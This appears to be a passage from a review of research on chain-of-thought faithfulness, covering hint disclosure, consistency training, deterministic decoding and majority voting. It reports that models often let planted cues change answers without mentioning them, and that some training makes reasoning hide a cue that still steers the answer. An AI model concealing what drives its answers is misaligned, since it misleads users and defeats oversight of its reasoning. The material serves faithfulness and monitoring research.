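Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried to make chains of thought more faithful by putting faithful examples in the prompt, fine-tuning models on such examples, and editing the models' internal activations. They concluded in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* that none of these methods worked reliably.

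Their early answering measure gives the model its chain of thought one step at a time, without inserted words, and records the probability of the final answer after each step. The score is the area above the curve. If the probability climbs steadily from 0.2 with no reasoning to 1 with all of it, the score is 0.4. If it climbs steadily from 0.9 instead, the score is 0.05, because the model already gave its final answer a high probability before any reasoning.

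Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on its most faithful chains of thought raised its faithfulness score on logic questions from 0.40 to 0.51 but made no clear difference on algebra. Llama-3-8B's score on the logic questions rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. Training Llama on correct answers without any reasoning raised its score to 0.65, which raises doubts about what the score measures. On a test of common misconceptions, one version of the training raised Llama's score from 0.23 to 0.27, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 50%.

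The newer results do not overturn this one, because they measure something different. Ley and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while Cheah and colleagues and Hase and Potts tested whether the text discloses an influence that the experimenters planted. A model could learn to report that it followed a hint and still settle on its answer before it starts to reason. Ley and colleagues trained models to imitate the best of their existing chains of thought, whereas Hase and Potts corrected the bad ones.

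The choice of test also affects what researchers conclude about larger models. Siegel and colleagues compared 75 models using inserted words and found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful. Hase and Potts found that before training, Qwen3-235B was no better at disclosing hints than a model with 4 billion parameters. On the early-answering test, GPT-4 was less faithful than GPT-3.5 Turbo and scored only 0.04 on questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4 could answer those questions just as well without reasoning, and the test counts that as unfaithful even if every step it wrote was sound.

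## Training a model to reason the same way with and without an irrelevant cue

Hase and Potts trained models to state when they followed a hint. Other researchers train models to stop following hints, so that hints don't affect the answer and the reasoning doesn't need to mention them. This method, which they call consistency training, aims for a kind of cross-input consistency, in which the model reasons and answers the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue.

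### Hints that change answers without appearing in the reasoning

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes one of their experiments, in which the prompt contained solved multiple-choice questions whose answer was always "(A)". Models then wrote chains of thought that justified "(A)" on a new question without mentioning the pattern. A user's remark that a particular answer might be right had a similar effect.

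Chua and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without a hint, the model reasons that oil spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, which supports option A. With a hint towards B, it argues that oil can break down and increase the supply. Someone who reads only the second argument cannot tell that the hint mattered. Voting over several samples would not reveal it either, because every sample starts from the same prompt, which contains the hint.

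*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared three reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, with seven ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ordinary models rarely mentioned such cues. The reasoning models mentioned them more often, though results varied widely between cues.

Models still often fail to acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of such hints and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. For hints that the user preferred a particular answer, the overall rate was 53.9%.

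These rates depend on the method used to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answer texts. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although the final texts may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final text will usually not learn about the hint.

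*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints directly into the models' reasoning, as thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln". These thoughts changed the models' responses, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible ones only 35.3% of the time and extreme ones 5.1% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This seems right in some cases, such as when a hint leads a model to look for arguments for B and those arguments lead it to answer B. The chain of thought then describes a real part of the process, but it leaves out the hint that started it, so a reader would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

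### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua and colleagues' method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a cue, and save its chain of thought and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the saved text when it sees the question with the cue.

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the loss

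loss = −log P(saved reasoning and answer | question with cue)

The method doesn't need correct answers. If the model reasons badly without the cue, it learns to reason equally badly with it. The cue sometimes points to the correct option, because a cue that was always wrong would teach the model to avoid the user's suggestion rather than ignore it.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples, half with a chain of thought and half without, plus 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The only cue in training was a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is (B) but I'm curious to hear what you think", which appeared in many wordings and at different places in the prompt. They tested the model on four question sets not used in training and on eight other kinds of cue, two of which needed their own tasks.

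The biased reasoning rate is how much more often the model gives a particular wrong answer when the cue points to it than when there is no cue. GPT-3.5 chose the suggested wrong answer 35.5% of the time with the suggestion and 12.5% without it, so its rate was 23 percentage points. The control in the table is a copy of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the original model's answers to questions without cues.

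| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (training cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Solved example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square next to a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of a bet, when judging if the bet was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
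| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The rate fell by 86% for the training cue and by 37% on average for the others. About a third of that 37% fall also occurred in the control, so some of it came from fine-tuning in general. The method barely helped with arguments for a wrong option, perhaps because the model copies their bad steps instead of just favouring an answer. It did not reduce the effect of the order of two texts, where there is no cue to ignore.

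Training also did not make the model's answers more consistent across rewordings of a question. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten different wordings and measured how much the answers varied, where 0 bits means the same answer every time. The variation was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after.

They also read 971 chains of thought to see whether BCT removed only the obviously bad arguments. In one example from before training, GPT-3.5 argues convincingly that a falling stock of capital goods produces growth, because businesses may be investing in newer technology. Coherent arguments for a cued wrong answer made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses before training and 15.1% after. This reduction is useful because human reviewers are least likely to catch the errors in coherent arguments.

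Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The model also got worse, from 52.4% to 45.0%, at tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistakes, so it may have learned to discount the user's text even when the task depends on it.

### Matching outputs or internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that trains the model's internal state instead of its text. As a model reads a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activation consistency training (ACT) pushes the activations for the cued prompt towards those for the clean one:

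loss = average of ‖ h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²

Here h denotes the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ denotes those of a frozen copy from before training. The average covers all layers and the tokens after the cue, which are the same in both prompts, and it involves no response text.

Before training any models, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B. While the model processed a prompt containing the cue, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. The table gives the results of the two training methods on MMLU questions, in percent.

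| Model | Avoids user's wrong answer: before, BCT, ACT | Accuracy without cue: before, BCT, ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9, 61.7, 64.0 | 61.0, 61.6, 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4, 80.0, 82.4 | 76.9, 78.7, 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1, 74.0, 73.3 | 65.9, 66.0, 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8, 79.5, 80.1 | 81.4, 82.3, 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0, 89.2, 86.7 | 90.3, 89.1, 87.8 |

Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that the methods work equally well against this kind of cue holds for the Gemma models but not for Gemini. On Gemini, ACT raised resistance by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points.

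The methods had larger side effects when Irpan and colleagues used them against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in something like a role-play. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered also fell, from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Both tests use requests that merely look harmful, so the loss in ordinary use would be smaller. With ACT, 52.2% of the attacks still succeeded, but Gemini answered more of the harmless requests than with BCT (81.4% and 95.2%). Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce unnecessary refusals.

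Both methods assume that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report that Africa and Mani (2026) made already sycophantic models more sycophantic by applying consistency training to them.

### How the same explanation can become more faithful

Suppose a loan officer adds the note "I'd turn this one down" to an application. The lending model refuses the loan and cites heavy debt, but it would have approved the same application without the note, so its explanation omits what changed the decision. If consistency training works, the note no longer affects the decision. The model may still cite heavy debt in the same words when it refuses other applicants, but those explanations no longer omit the influence of a note.

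This training is meant to make explanations true by changing the model's answers, which was only a possible side effect of explanation-consistency fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues define faithfulness much as Mayne and colleagues do, by how well an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. They argue that removing a hidden cue's influence makes prediction easier.

The argument covers only the cue that the researchers add. If the applicant's postcode influences the decision but the reasoning never mentions it, the saved text omits it too, and BCT trains the model to reproduce that text. Removing the postcode's influence would require pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, and someone would first have to suspect that the postcode matters.

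An older method, explanation-based fine-tuning, also tries to change what a decision depends on. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on data in which an irrelevant feature went along with the correct label, then tested it on data without that feature. They trained one copy to give only the label and another to give an explanation as well. On all four tasks, the copy that gave explanations lost less accuracy than the other, with a difference of 1.2 to 15.4 points. Training on explanations written by a model also worked. The accuracy figures suggest that training with explanations made the model's answers rely less on the irrelevant feature, but they can't show whether its explanations described what the answers did rely on.

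### When a model follows a cue but no longer mentions it

BCT trains on reasoning that never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it in response to a prompt without the cue. The model can therefore reduce its loss by ignoring the cue, not mentioning it, or both.

Suppose the officer's note turns 40 of 100 approvals into refusals, and the reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40. After training, the note causes 30 refusals and the reasoning never mentions it. The note's influence has fallen by a quarter, but 30 refusals still have a hidden cause, as before, and an auditor who searches the reasoning for the note will now find nothing. If the note caused only 5 refusals after training, the result would be much better overall, although those 5 would be just as hard to find.

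These outcomes differ in how often the cue changes the answer and, when it does, how often the reasoning mentions the cue.

hidden influence = share of answers the cue changed × (1 − share of those that mention it)

In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 before training, and either 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 or 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 after training.

Irpan and colleagues scored the models' answers but did not check whether the explanations mentioned the cue. They ran Gemini with its reasoning switched off.

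Chua and colleagues read responses in which GPT-3.5 gave the answer the user had suggested. The model mentioned the suggestion in 4% of 84 responses before training and 0% of 42 after it. This drop could be chance, because a sample of 42 would contain no mentions about one time in five if the true rate were still 4%. The suggestion also probably didn't influence most of the 42 answers, since the trained model gave the suggested answer 15.6% of the time and the original model gave it 12.5% of the time with no suggestion.

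This gap hardly matters for GPT-3.5. It mentions the cue 4% of the time, so training can't reduce disclosure by much, and nearly all of the fall in its biased reasoning rate from 23 to 3 is a real reduction in hidden influence. Training could reduce disclosure much more in reasoning models that often acknowledge hints.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, measured how often a cue changed the answer and how often the reasoning then mentioned it, in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, a reasoning model. They used an argument for a wrong option as the training cue and tested the models on hard exam questions. BCT made both models follow the training cue less. But among the answers that still switched to the cued option, it substantially reduced how often the reasoning mentioned the cue, both for the training cue and on average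 for five others. For GPT OSS, those other cues still changed the answer about as often as before BCT, while the reasoning mentioned them less, which is the bad outcome in the lending example.

Some of the fall in mentions could be a statistical artefact. Imran and colleagues sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some answers switch by chance, and in those cases the cue had no influence for the reasoning to disclose. Suppose the cue causes 40 switches, half of them acknowledged, and another 10 happen by chance, with no mention of the cue. The measured disclosure rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If training reduces the switches caused by the cue to 10 and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 5 out of 20, or 25%, although the model still acknowledges half of the switches the cue causes.

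This can't easily explain the whole result, because Imran and colleagues' own method reduced switching on Llama's untrained cues just as much without a significant fall in disclosure. They call it rate matching. It samples 128 responses with the cue and 128 without, and rewards the model for giving the cued answer equally often in both cases:

reward = −(rate with cue − rate without cue) × (1 if the response gives the cued answer, otherwise 0, minus the rate with cue)

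If the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response with that answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.4 = 0.14. The reward depends only on the answer, so mentioning the cue in the reasoning doesn't lower it.

With rate matching, disclosure did not fall significantly for any untrained cue on either model, and average disclosure rose on GPT OSS. However, disclosure of the training cue fell on GPT OSS, so scoring only answers does not fully prevent training from reducing disclosure. The method also needs far more computation, with 16,384 responses sampled for 64 training questions.

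Imran and colleagues count any text that would make no sense without the cue as a mention of it, and acknowledge that this probably overstates what an outsider would notice. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a test closer to an auditor's position. A model sees messages that reveal the user's politics, then gives advice on a question such as clean-energy tax credits. The researchers check whether the advice shifts to suit the user, and whether a second model can detect the shift from the chain of thought alone.

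### Useful cues and cues in new places

Consistency training seems to make models less responsive to good suggestions as well as bad ones. Gupta and colleagues compared BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. Each method reduced the influence of correct and wrong suggestions by about the same amount. Two versions of BCT that accounted for whether the suggestion was correct mostly just weakened the training.

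If a suggestion deserves some weight, the model should use it and mention it. Hase and Potts's rewards for disclosure encourage models to do both, so they suit this case better than training that removes the suggestion's influence.

The training also worked much better when the cue appeared in the same position in testing as in training. Gupta and colleagues placed nearly all their training cues before the question. When they tested with the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama follow them more often than before training. On Llama, rate matching depended least on the cue's position. Training BCT with cues in several positions, as Chua and colleagues had done, made it work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

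Gupta and colleagues also traced the remaining errors to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Resetting these heads to their values for the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, much as it did before training. Cues therefore still seem to influence the answer through the same heads, but less strongly.

The models in these experiments answered with a single letter, so the results do not show whether they would have disclosed the remaining influence. A lending model trained to ignore notes at the top of the file might still follow one at the bottom, and if the training used BCT, its reasoning might be less likely to mention that note.

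## Deterministic decoding and voting over sampled reasoning

Almost every method so far involves training the model. Changing how the software turns the model's probabilities into text takes less compute and leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can remove the randomness, so that every run gives the same explanation, or sample many chains of thought and take a majority vote over their answers.

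### Temperature zero and near-ties

Suppose a lending model has refused an application and is about to name the reason, with a probability of 0.55 for "debt" and 0.45 for "postcode". A temperature of T changes the probability of each token to

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ ( p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … )

The lower the temperature, the more often the model cites debt.

| Temperature | Probability of "debt" | Chance that two runs give the same reason |
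|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 79% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

(The formula breaks down at exactly 0, so the software simply picks the most likely token. Researchers call this greedy decoding.)

At temperature 0, repeat consistency is perfect, but the probabilities the model assigns to each reason are unchanged. An applicant who asks ten times will read "debt" ten times and may conclude that her postcode played no part. At temperature 1, she would see both reasons about equally often. If both factors contributed to the refusal, as they did for the applicant with 50 points, the varied explanations are more informative than the identical ones.

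Greedy decoding may also miss the most likely reason when that reason can be worded in several ways. If the next token is "income" with probability 0.4, "debt" with 0.35 and "loans" with 0.25, greedy decoding picks "income", although 60% of samples would mention borrowing.

When two explanations are nearly tied, decoding at temperature 0 can even make explanations less consistent across similar applications. If a trivial edit to the form changes the probabilities of "debt" and "postcode" from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.49 and 0.51, the explanation at temperature 0 will switch from "debt" to "postcode", while a batch of sampled explanations will look much the same.

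### Why temperature zero still gives different texts

The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature 0. The differences start with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the computer rounds away the 0.1 in the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

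*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the operations a language model needs to produce text normally add numbers in a fixed order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result each time. The paper therefore disputes a common explanation for nondeterminism, which is that the many processors in a graphics chip may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

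They trace the variation to batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and it splits up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep its processors busy. The batch size depends on how many people are using the server, so the same request can get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. These differences matter only when the top two tokens are almost tied, but once one token changes, everything after it can change too.

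Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The 992-to-8 split shows how often rounding changed which token ranked first, not how strongly the model preferred "Queens". Because rounding errors are so small, the two tokens were probably almost tied, and ordinary sampling might have produced each about equally often.

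The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting three basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When computing attention, for instance, ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts another. The new version always uses parts of 256 terms, with the remaining 232 in the last part. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. The new version is slower, however. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after an improvement.

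Reproducible output is useful for testing explanations. If someone inserts a word into a prompt and the answer changes, they know that the word, not server load, caused the change. But reproducibility doesn't make explanations more faithful. A lender that wrongly writes "insufficient income" on every refusal would still do so, with identical wording each time.

### Voting on the answer

Self-consistency voting keeps the randomness and makes use of it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method as a replacement for greedy decoding:

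1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples that include reasoning.
2. Sample m chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

As a formula, with aᵢ for the answer of the i-th chain, this is

final answer = the a that maximises 1(a₁ = a) + 1(a₂ = a) + … + 1(aₘ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the i-th answer is a, and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues use "self-consistency" differently from the papers discussed earlier, because they require only the final answers to agree. *Position* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include the faithfulness of chains of thought.

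Voting is based on the idea that a problem often has several correct solutions that all lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B improved from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. UL2, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models solve most of these problems with a single chain of thought.

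*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the statistics of majority voting. If samples are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority answer is almost certain to be right given enough samples. Voting can select the right answer even when the model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are scattered. In practice, the gains diminish after about 40 samples.

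None of this helps if the model's most common answer is wrong. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats voting as a way to estimate the model's probability of giving each answer from random samples. More samples make the estimate more accurate, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer.

The formula contains no term for the reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe this as "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths, which means adding up an answer's probability over all the chains that lead to it. Two chains that reach the same answer for incompatible reasons count as two votes for that answer.

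Later variants count the votes differently. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) has the model rank several answers in each run, then combines the rankings with election methods such as instant-runoff voting. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cuts each reasoning chain short, has the model write the rest again, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. On maths and science questions, this matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

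Both variants are designed to produce correct answers. An answer that keeps reappearing may follow from the reasoning before the cut, but it may also have been determined before the model wrote any reasoning.

### Fourteen refusals and three reasons

Suppose a lender samples 20 chains of thought for one loan application. Fourteen end in refusal and six in approval. Of the 14 refusals, six are based on debt, five on credit history and three on income. There is a clear majority for refusal, but the lender still has to give the applicant a reason. Debt is the most common reason, but it accounts for only 43% of the refusals.

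If the software shows one of the 14 chains at random, an applicant who asks twice will get the same reason only 36% of the time:

(6² + 5² + 3²) ÷ 14² = 0.36

So the vote can make the verdict stable while the explanations still vary a great deal. Always showing the most common reason would help a little, but debt leads credit history by a single run. If the lender drew another 20 chains from the same model, credit history would come out ahead about a third of the time. (Counting reasons also requires software that can recognise the same reason in different words, which is easier if the model has to choose from a fixed list.)

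No single chain explains the vote, either, because no single run decided it. If any one of the 14 refusals had been an approval, the remaining 13 would still have been a majority of the 20 runs. "Fourteen of 20 runs ended in refusal" is a faithful account of how the software reached its verdict, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

A more helpful approach is to ask how the vote would have gone without each reason. If the six runs that cited debt had approved the loan instead, approval would have won 12 to 8. If the five that cited credit history had switched, approval would have won 11 to 9. If the three that cited income had switched, refusal would still have won 11 to 9. The best explanation would therefore name both debt and credit history, although none of the 20 chains named both.

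This calculation assumes that the stated reasons caused the individual refusals, and that without its stated reason, a run would have ended in approval rather than refusal on other grounds. The lender could check this by deleting the debt from the application and sampling 20 new chains.

### Choosing or merging the text to show

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared ways to pick an explanation after a vote. They sampled ten chains per question from Llama-2 70B on StrategyQA and chose among those that agreed with the majority. Besides picking one at random or taking the most probable, they tried two scores. One was word overlap with the question and answer, ignoring very common words:

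overlap = number of words in both texts ÷ number of words in either text

The other, called entailment, was the model's own estimate of the probability that the chain and the question-answer pair supported each other. The paper's preferred method, SEA-CoT, adds the two scores and picks the chain with the highest total.

They tested the chosen explanations in four ways, with these results:

| How they chose the chain | Answer changes after a paraphrase (lower is better) | New explanation ignores an edit to the question (lower is better) | Answer changes after an added mistake (higher is better) | Help to a student model (higher is better) |
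|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.1% | 6.4% | 62.2% | 11.9 |
| Most probable | 1.8% | 6.6% | 61.8% | 12.6 |
| Overlap | 1.6% | 5.0% | 70.8% | 14.9 |
| Entailment | 2.4% | 5.5% | 70.0% | 13.5 |
| Overlap plus entailment | 1.2% | 3.8% | 61.2% | 17.0 |

The most probable chain did no better than a random one on the two faithfulness tests, in which the researchers edit the question or add a mistake. This fits an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that weighting votes by each chain's length-adjusted probability hardly changed accuracy, because the model assigned the chains about equal probabilities.

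SEA-CoT looks best on three of the four tests, but its advantage on edited questions may come partly from copying. An explanation fails that test only if it shares no words with the edit, and SEA-CoT favors explanations that share words with the question, which includes the edit. Siegel and colleagues closed much the same loophole with Phi-CCT. On added mistakes, where copying should help less, SEA-CoT does no better than a random choice.

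If SEA-CoT's scores tracked faithfulness, giving it more chains to choose from should have helped, but the results were mixed. The share of explanations that ignored the edit rose from 3.8% with ten chains to 6.0% with 30 and 6.5% with 50, which is about the level of a random choice from ten. The result on added mistakes improved from 61% to 68%.

These tests also examine one chain at a time. They can show that a model's answer depends on that chain, but not that the chain explains the outcome of a vote among ten chains. In the lending example, SEA-CoT might show the applicant a chain about income because its wording fits a refusal well, although only three of the 14 refusals cited income.

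*LLM Post-Training* (2025) lists universal self-consistency among the extensions of voting. This method gives all the sampled responses to a language model and asks it to pick the one most consistent with the rest. It doesn't need to count identical answers, so it also works for tasks such as summarisation. For the lender, it would probably pick a chain about debt. The applicant would then read an explanation that at least one run produced, but she would not learn about the five runs that cited credit history.

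Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, also object that a vote leaves no single chain to serve as the explanation. Their method, multi-chain reasoning, replaces the vote with a second model that reads five chains, writes a new chain of thought based on them, and then gives the final answer. In an example that shows three chains for the question "Did Brad Peyton need to know about seismology?", most of the chains reached the answer "no". The second model combined facts from all three (seismology is the study of earthquakes, *San Andreas* is a film, and Peyton is a film director) and answered correctly.

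This is a better design for explanations because the reader sees the text that came just before the answer and could have caused it. The method was also more accurate than a five-chain vote on all seven question sets, by 0.6 to 5.7 points with the main model. But the second model's answer could still fail to follow from its explanation. Yoran and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from each set and found that the explanation was right in 17% of those from StrategyQA and 40% of those from QuaRTz, a set of questions about cause and effect.

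Merging is also rarer than the method's name suggests. On StrategyQA, 20% of the explanations combined sentences from different chains. In a sample of 50 of these, 10% were better than every individual chain and the other 90% paraphrased one chain, so merging improved perhaps 2% of all explanations.

In Yoran and colleagues' study, four authors rated 600 explanations and found 82% highly relevant to the question. They then answered questions using only the highly relevant explanations, and their answers matched the model's in 90% of cases. They present this agreement as evidence of faithfulness, but it is closer to a measure of verdict support, which can be high even when the stated reason is false.

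### A bias shared by most runs

Voting can correct errors that occur in a minority of runs, but it reinforces those that most runs share. Suppose an irrelevant note in the application sways 80% of runs towards refusal and the rest approve. The chance that at least three of five independent runs refuse is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

With 21 runs, it is 99.9%. If the chains don't mention the note, as often happens in tests with hidden cues, the applicant gets a near-unanimous decision with plausible reasons that don't reveal the bias.

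If the note influences only 40% of runs, a five-run vote follows it 32% of the time, and a 21-run vote about 17%. Voting helps here because the note affects fewer decisions, which also makes an explanation that doesn't mention the note less misleading.

When a decision is close, a vote can turn a small bias into a large one. For example, two equally qualified job applicants with different names might get interviews in 55% and 45% of runs. A five-run vote would increase the gap from 10 percentage points to 19, and a 21-run vote would increase it to about 36. The votes are more repeatable than single runs, but they also increase the effect of the name.

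### Answering before the reasoning

Voting might still improve faithfulness if runs whose answers depended on their reasoning agreed with one another more often than runs whose reasoning only justified a guess. Testing this requires a way to tell whether the reasoning in each run affected the answer. One candidate is the early-answering test, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and Ley and colleagues used a version of it. The tester asks the model for its answer after only part of the chain of thought, or none of it, and counts an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

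The test shows whether a model could have answered without its reasoning, not whether it did. A clerk who knows a column's total by heart may still add up the figures before she reports it. She would fail the test, even though her working accurately shows how she got the total.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between sufficiency and necessity in a chain of thought. A chain is sufficient if it contains everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if the model actually uses it rather than going straight from the prompt to the answer. Early answering is evidence about whether the chain is necessary, but it can't show whether the chain is sufficient, because the model may depend on both its reasoning and a hint that the reasoning leaves out.

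Scores on the test also depend on how hard the questions are. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning on easier addition problems, and often in larger models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later, consistent findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

### Mehta's experiment

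Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, combined the test with voting. He gave four models 100 GSM8K problems and sampled 1, 5 or 20 chains of thought per problem at a temperature of 0.7. In a separate prompt, at temperature 0, he requested "ONLY the final numeric answer". Each chain scored 1 if its answer differed from this early answer and 0 if it matched. He used the average score as his measure of faithfulness.

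| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Early-answering score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model. GPT-5.2 became more accurate with little change in faithfulness, while Claude Opus 4.5 became slightly less accurate and much more faithful. He suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 "overthinks" when it has to write several chains, doubting answers that were right at first.

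The scores are easiest to interpret for DeepSeek. It was right 98% of the time with a single chain, so when its early answer differed from its final one, the early answer was nearly always wrong. Its score of 0.44 therefore means that it got roughly 44% of the problems wrong without written reasoning. A model that could solve more of them without written reasoning would have scored lower, even if it wrote the same chains.

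### Why the number of samples should not matter

Mehta's score is an average over individual chains, and the vote plays no part in it. If q is the probability that one chain's answer differs from the early answer, the expected score with N chains is

(q + q + … + q) ÷ N = q

which is the same for 1, 5 or 20 chains. More samples make the estimate of q more precise but should not systematically change it. The early answer should not change either, since the prompt that asks for it is the same whatever N is.

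Overthinking can't explain the jump from 0.27 to 0.89. The model generates each of the five chains in a separate request, so the other four can't influence its answer.

Chance can't explain it either. Mehta gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.31 for Claude's first score. That is too narrow for 100 yes/no results, which would give about 0.18 to 0.36, but even the wider interval is far below 0.89.

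The numbers are also inconsistent. With one sample, Claude's reasoning led to 78 right answers, and only 27 answers differed from the early ones, so at least 51 of the early answers were right. If those early answers stayed the same and only 11% of the later chains agreed with them, at most about 60% of the later chains could have been right. But single chains were right 78% of the time, and the five-chain vote was right 74.3% of the time.

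Most likely, something went wrong with the early answers or with the program that extracted them. For example, if a request failed and the program recorded a blank, the blank would differ from any number, so the chain would count as faithful. Mehta does not report how many requests failed.

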